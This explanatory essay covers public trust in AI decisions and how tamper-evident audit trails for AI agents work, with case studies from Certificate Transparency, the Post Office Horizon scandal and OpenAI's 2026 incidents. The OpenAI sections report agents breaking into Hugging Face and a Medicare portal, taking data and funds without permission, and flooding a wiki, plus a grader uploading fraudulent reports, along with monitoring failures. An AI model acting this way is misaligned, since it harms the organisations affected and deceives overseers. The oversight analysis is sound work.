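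People were much less willing to let AI make decisions than to let it help. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked how communities should make decisions, 49.7% chose an AI that would help people understand the issues but leave the decision to them. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) reports that only 3.7% were willing to let AI decide, apparently in answer to the same question.

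In the Project's surveys, 37% of people agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, so doubts about competence can't fully explain the 3.7%. People may think that residents have a right to decide on local taxes or permits, however good the AI's judgement is. A better explanation of the AI's reasoning would not change that view.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 72% of US adults had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters that affect someone's prospects, such as hiring, loans or parole.

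People already delegate more for everyday tasks. EY's *AI could increasingly take over decision‑making from humans* (2026) surveyed over 18,000 people and found that 16% had used AI systems that acted for them without human intervention. This is consistent with the 3.7%, since someone may let software reorder groceries but object to it setting property taxes.

### Where the records and surveys conflict

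Surveys and usage records conflict most sharply on whether people want AI to ask permission before acting. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* found that about eight in ten people preferred systems that ask first in high-stakes matters, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, even if this made them slower. Claude Code asks for permission by default, but experienced users turned off these requests in over 40% of sessions.

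Part of the conflict may come from the stakes. A developer can often reverse a bad change to a program, while a payment to the wrong person may be hard to recover. Three-quarters of the Project's participants considered automatic refunds for AI's financial mistakes very important. The participants were also only imagining requests for approval, while the developers had to answer them all day. A person can want an agent to ask first and still stop reading after many questions. A study that gave members of the public an agent to handle small payments, and recorded how long they kept the requests on, would show which explanation matters more.

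Usage records and surveys match more closely on stepping in when something goes wrong. Developers who gave Claude Code more freedom still interrupted it, and in the Project's survey, 94% of people who used AI daily at work wanted a human to intervene when it made an error. Both groups seem to accept less control over each step if they can still correct the result.

The records and surveys rarely include whether the AI was right, so they don't show whether people's trust was deserved. The 55% who trust chatbots may be using good systems or may have failed to notice bad advice, and a developer who never interrupts an agent may have an excellent one or may be missing its mistakes.

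Anthropic's figures for its own staff come closest to filling this gap. Between August and December 2025, the average number of employee interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less makes sense as an agent improves, but Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the averages do not show whether employees intervened at the right times.

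To measure that, independent engineers could judge a sample of the actions that users had allowed or stopped, without knowing what the users had decided. The engineers would need a record of what the agent did and what the user could see at the time.

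## Audit trails: how they work and how they have fared

Engineers who judge an AI agent's past actions depend on its audit trail, and the company that keeps the trail may have the most to lose from its contents. Outsiders therefore worry that someone altered the record, or that it was wrong or incomplete from the start. Cryptography can expose alterations, but it does little about original errors and gaps.

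### How a log exposes later changes

A tamper-evident log does not prevent anyone from changing an entry, but it makes the change show. It uses fingerprints, also called hashes, which are numbers that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and a different text almost certainly gives a different one. The log links its entries as follows:

1. The software writes the first entry and calculates its fingerprint.
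2. It copies that fingerprint into the second entry, then calculates a fingerprint for the whole second entry, including the copied number.
3. It does the same for every later entry.
4. Someone outside the company keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint.

Suppose an AI agent pays three invoices, for £120, £45 and £300. To keep the arithmetic short, we calculate each entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 31, adding the payment, and taking the remainder after dividing by 997. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so it uses 1 instead.

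| Entry | Payment | Number carried over from the entry before | Entry's own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £120 | 1 | 151 |
| 2 | £45 | 151 | 738 |
| 3 | £300 | 738 | 247 |

For the second entry, 31 × 151 + 45 is 4,726, which leaves 738 after division by 997.

Suppose a dishonest employee takes £405 and changes the second payment to £450 to hide the theft. The second entry's fingerprint becomes 146, but the third entry still contains 738, so anyone who repeats the calculation will see the mismatch. A more careful thief would also replace the 738 in the third entry with 146. That changes the third entry's fingerprint from 247 to 838, so anyone who compares it with the outsider's copy will detect the forgery.

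Without the outside copy, someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint and produce a false but consistent record. They could also delete the third entry, and the remaining two would still match.

Real logs need a much stronger formula than this one, which gives a payment of £1,042 the same fingerprint as a payment of £45 because the two differ by exactly 997. Many use a formula called SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same result.

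If all the fingerprints match, an auditor knows that nobody has changed, removed or reordered these entries since the outsider copied the last fingerprint. But the agent could have made a fourth payment that the software never logged, and the fingerprints would still match. They would also match if an entry was false when the software wrote it, and even an accurate log helps only if someone reads it.

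These gaps can matter more than tampering. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmful actions, and the software logs 950 of them and describes 900 accurately. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of the entries would find about 90 accurate descriptions of harm. If nobody was tampering with the log, better protection against tampering would not raise that number, but reading half the entries would raise it to about 450.

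### Draft standards for recording AI agents

Engineers are trying to write common rules for agents' audit trails through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Two proposals from 2026 are Internet-Drafts, working documents that last at most six months and that the IETF says people should cite only as "work in progress". Their contents may change, and nobody has to follow them.

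*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for audit records. Each record would include the agent's identity and software version, the time, the type of action, the outcome, and a SHA-256 hash of the previous record.

The draft also specifies when the software must write some records. Suppose an agent tries to transfer money and a safety rule blocks it. If the software logs the refusal only afterwards, an auditor can't tell whether the rule stopped the transfer or someone added the entry to make the company look careful. Sharif would therefore require the software to record a decision to refuse an action, or to refer it to a human, before anything else happens. For high-risk systems, the same would apply to any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message.

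However, each record's timing label comes from the software that wrote it. A false label would break the draft's rules, but the fingerprints would still match. For deployments with strong identity checks, Sharif recommends adding a timestamp from an outside authority. The timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time, but an auditor would still need separate evidence of when the action happened.

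Privacy law creates another difficulty. People can sometimes demand that a company erase their data, but erasing an entry would break the chain. Sharif's solution is to replace the entry's content with a marker that keeps the chain intact. The log can also keep a fingerprint of the original content. An auditor can use it to check whether a copy that turns up later matches the original, but nobody can recover the content from the fingerprint alone. An auditor who finds many of these markers would have to ask who authorised the deletions.

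Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, focus more on who writes the records. They argue that an agent's own log may be useful to its operator but cannot by itself give outsiders evidence that the operator can't deny. In their design, the user's software, the agent and any outside service each keep a record, and a shared identifier links the three records.

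Suppose someone asks an agent to book a restaurant table and pay a deposit of up to £50. The user's app records the request, the agent records its decision, and the booking service records what the agent asked it to do. If the agent pays £200 and leaves this out of its record, the booking service still has a record of the payment. Comparing the records can reveal omissions that fingerprints cannot, as long as the parties keep their records independently and an auditor can see them all.

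The design has two optional additions, attestation and a transparency log. Attestation provides evidence of what software was running, and in what configuration, when it produced a record. A transparency log is a list that its operator can add to but not rewrite. It issues a receipt for each record, so nobody can plausibly deny that the record existed when the receipt was issued.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz say that the auditor does not have to trust the agent. The auditor must still trust whoever runs the recording software, and their draft allows this to be the company that runs the agent. They warn that a recorder and an agent under the same control could collude, and suggest an independent recorder or a transparency log as a remedy. The draft was set to expire on 19 November 2026.

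### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make some logging compulsory. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. Suppliers and users of these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can demand access to a supplier's logs.

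These duties do not apply yet. Sharif's draft gives the original start date of 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 12 does not mention chained fingerprints or outside copies, so a company might comply with a log it could rewrite, unless technical standards require more. The Act gives some people affected by a high-risk system's decision a right to an explanation of the system's role, but no right to read the log. A rejected job applicant would depend on the employer, the supplier or a regulator to read it.

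### Certificate Transparency: a log that outsiders read

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that helps protect internet users from fake websites. When someone visits their bank's site, the browser looks for a certificate, a digital document confirming that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these documents, and most can issue one for any website. A single careless authority can therefore give an impostor a certificate that browsers will accept.

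In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and obtained hundreds of fraudulent certificates, including one used to intercept the Google traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that July but did not disclose it. The public found out at the end of August, after a Gmail user in Iran reported a browser warning.

Three Google engineers, Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, published the design for Certificate Transparency in 2013. Certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in logs that anyone can search. Google's Chrome browser has required this for new certificates since 2018. An authority could still leave a certificate out, but Chrome would reject it, so it would be of little use to an impostor. This requirement addresses missing entries, a problem that fingerprints alone can't solve.

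The logs arrange their fingerprints in a tree instead of a chain. The software combines the certificates' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint is left. To prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion, the operator has to supply only about 30 fingerprints, because 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. In a simple chain, someone checking an early entry might have to recalculate every entry after it.

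In September 2015 Google found certificates in the logs that it had never requested for its own web address. They came from a subsidiary of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. Symantec said that employees had created them during internal tests, and it initially counted 23 such certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs. When Symantec looked again, it found another 164 for real websites and 2,458 for unregistered web addresses. More problems came to light in 2017, and the main browser makers decided to phase out Symantec's certificates. Symantec then sold its certificate business.

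Google did not have to trust Symantec's count, because it could read the logs and knew which certificates it had requested. Ordinary internet users, however, still rely on website owners to look for unauthorised certificates, on browser makers to enforce the rules and on log operators to show everyone the same list. Chrome reduces its users' dependence on any one log operator by requiring evidence from at least two logs run by different operators.

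The system can fail when nobody checks the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued, without permission, 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Anyone could have found them in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, after other people had noticed them. Cloudflare, which offers its customers alerts about new certificates, admitted that its own monitoring had failed.

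### Horizon: records believed over people

The British Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches and had to make good any losses they were responsible for. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often demanded the money from the subpostmaster, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data, and some went to prison. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of those convicted.

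Many of the shortfalls did not exist. In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied.

Horizon's audit trail was an archive of branch transactions kept by Fujitsu. Fujitsu's witnesses told courts that checksums, a kind of fingerprint, protected the archive from later changes. But if a bug recorded a payment twice before the data reached the archive, the checksum would not reveal the error, because it could only detect changes made afterward.

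The law made such mistakes harder to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who used computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then removed this requirement, and courts presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not. Fujitsu and the Post Office controlled the technical records that subpostmasters needed to produce such evidence. The Post Office could order detailed transaction data from Fujitsu but did not always do so before prosecuting. When subpostmasters later sued, the Post Office resisted handing over Fujitsu's log of known errors.

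Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, repeatedly rang the Post Office's helpline about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer and lost in 2007. The court ordered him to pay costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

The Post Office defended Horizon by saying that it handled huge numbers of transactions correctly, which was true but did not show that any particular shortfall was real. If 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month and the system shows a false shortfall in one balance in 10,000, it is 99.99% accurate but still produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. If another 14 subpostmasters a year steal enough to cause a real shortfall, about half of those under suspicion are innocent. A court needs to know what share of reported shortfalls are false, which is very different from the system's overall error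 rate.

Subpostmasters had strong reason to check Horizon's records but lacked the access and money to do so. A group of 555 eventually sued the Post Office, which settled in 2019 for £57.75 million. Legal and other costs took about £46 million of that, leaving an average of roughly £20,000 each. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by law in 2024.

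With Horizon's audit trail, people had to place more trust in its keepers. With paper accounts, an accused subpostmaster could have examined the same pages as the accuser. Subpostmasters using Horizon could see only part of the record, and courts gave that record more weight than their testimony.

### OpenAI in 2026: records that nobody read for months

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

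OpenAI later set up a public page for cases in which its models acted in ways it had not authorised. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases on it by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The latest four happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

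In two of these four cases, the records contained a clear warning sign, because the agent had questioned in its written reasoning whether its actions were ethical. One of these agents downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission, and the other spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. The spending took place on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September.

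OpenAI also uses AI models to grade other models' work, which raises the question of who checks the graders. An automated grader did not consistently flag the hospital-data agent's behaviour. In the most recent case, on 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation.

OpenAI says it has since strengthened its security and extended its monitoring for such behaviour to all its evaluations and all reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful results.

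The 19 cases do not show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, because the company chooses what to publish, and a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more cases than one that doesn't. Holding disclosures against OpenAI would give its competitors a reason not to search their own records.

### The Medicare portal

One of the June incidents affected Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia and retrieved public and non-public data. The table combines the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament, with a date from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

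| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials have all heard by about this date | 92 |
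| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident in its own records and at least another 29 to tell the agency. Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay, but the second came from a decision about when to tell the people affected.

*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthony Albanese's complaint about the wait. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. An early warning may be wrong or incomplete, which is a reason to wait, but it can let an agency start fixing a weakness before it has the full story.

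The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day, so nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The news then took more than a week to reach all the senior officials responsible.

Once the email arrived, the agency could test part of OpenAI's account itself, and it confirmed the weakness within five days. OpenAI's statement that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information was harder to check. The company offered supporting evidence, but this would come from the organisation whose agent had broken in. The portal's own records would be a better test if they were complete, which is why Kuehlewind and Birkholz want outside services, as well as agents, to keep records.

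### What outsiders found and how OpenAI responded

Outsiders uncovered another episode from a record that OpenAI did not control. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their report on 4 September.

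OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cited a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks. It added that an EU code of practice OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that the wiki episode did not clearly count as either.

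OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports of concerning behaviour. The voluntary framework gives outsiders information they would probably not otherwise have, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing embarrassing cases that no law clearly required it to report. But the order of events suggests that discovery by outsiders helped prompt the framework, and outsiders still can't tell which cases OpenAI has left out.

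OpenAI gave outside investigators more direct access when they examined the Hugging Face break-in. It brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. The report also states that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed no information important to the conclusions.

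That assurance covers what OpenAI removed from the report, but not records the investigators never saw. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR had to rely on OpenAI for access. This is still better than relying on OpenAI alone, because METR could ask its own questions and had its own reputation to protect. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

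### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out.

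The researchers say OpenAI put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter, the researchers say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

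Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. OpenAI has not said exactly what the researchers did, and it may have good reasons to keep the details private. A company that invites an evaluator in can still limit what its staff share, since some information could help attackers or reveal customers' data. But it could also use those limits to punish people who tell an evaluator something embarrassing. To tell the difference, someone independent would have to see the messages, the policies and the findings of the company's investigation.

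The dismissals could weaken outside checking even if OpenAI's account is correct. Investigators with six days at a company need employees to tell them which records matter and what is missing. OpenAI promises in a written policy to protect staff from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith, but employees who are unsure how the company will apply that promise may say less. The three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI disputes their version of events, and nobody has published evidence of how its other employees reacted.

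### What the three cases have in common

In all three cases, a record helped most when someone independent could read it, had a reason to, and could get the findings acted on.

| Case | Independent access | Who had a reason to look | Consequences of what they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Anyone can search the logs | Website owners and browser makers | Browsers can stop accepting an authority's certificates |
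| Horizon | Subpostmasters could see only part of the record | Subpostmasters | Few for the Post Office until the subpostmasters sued together |
| OpenAI | Full for the wiki's edit history, limited for the company's own records | Outside researchers, METR and the Australian government | Bad publicity, political pressure and a voluntary reporting framework |

Cloudflare had both access and a reason to look, but it still missed certificates that anyone could have found. The subpostmasters had a strong reason to look but lacked access. Consequences also matter, because a company that loses nothing when outsiders find a problem has little incentive to fix it. In the laboratory, liability similarly did more than verifiability to keep sellers honest.

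The cases also differ in how far the record reduced the need for trust. Google could check Symantec's count, so it no longer had to trust Symantec on that point. The Australian government had to trust OpenAI about part of the breach, and the subpostmasters depended on the Post Office and Fujitsu. All three organisations under suspicion had records, and the main difference was who could examine them.

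Three chosen cases cannot show how often audit trails succeed or fail. These became well known because something went wrong, and a log that deterred misconduct would not have made the news. The cases also differ too much for us to tell how much each condition contributed, or whether any of them is necessary. Only one involves AI, and it is still unfolding. No one measured the trust of the people involved before and after they gained access to a record, so we can learn little from these cases about whether audit trails crowd out trust.

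A larger test may start soon. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments that companies signed with the US president in September.

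How much these auditors find will depend partly on whether they can speak to employees in private and choose which records to examine. An auditor who sees only what the company selects is in much the same position as a subpostmaster who could see only part of Horizon's data. The auditors will also depend on the companies for income, which may make them lenient. Researchers could learn a lot by comparing what the auditors report with the incidents that outsiders later discover.
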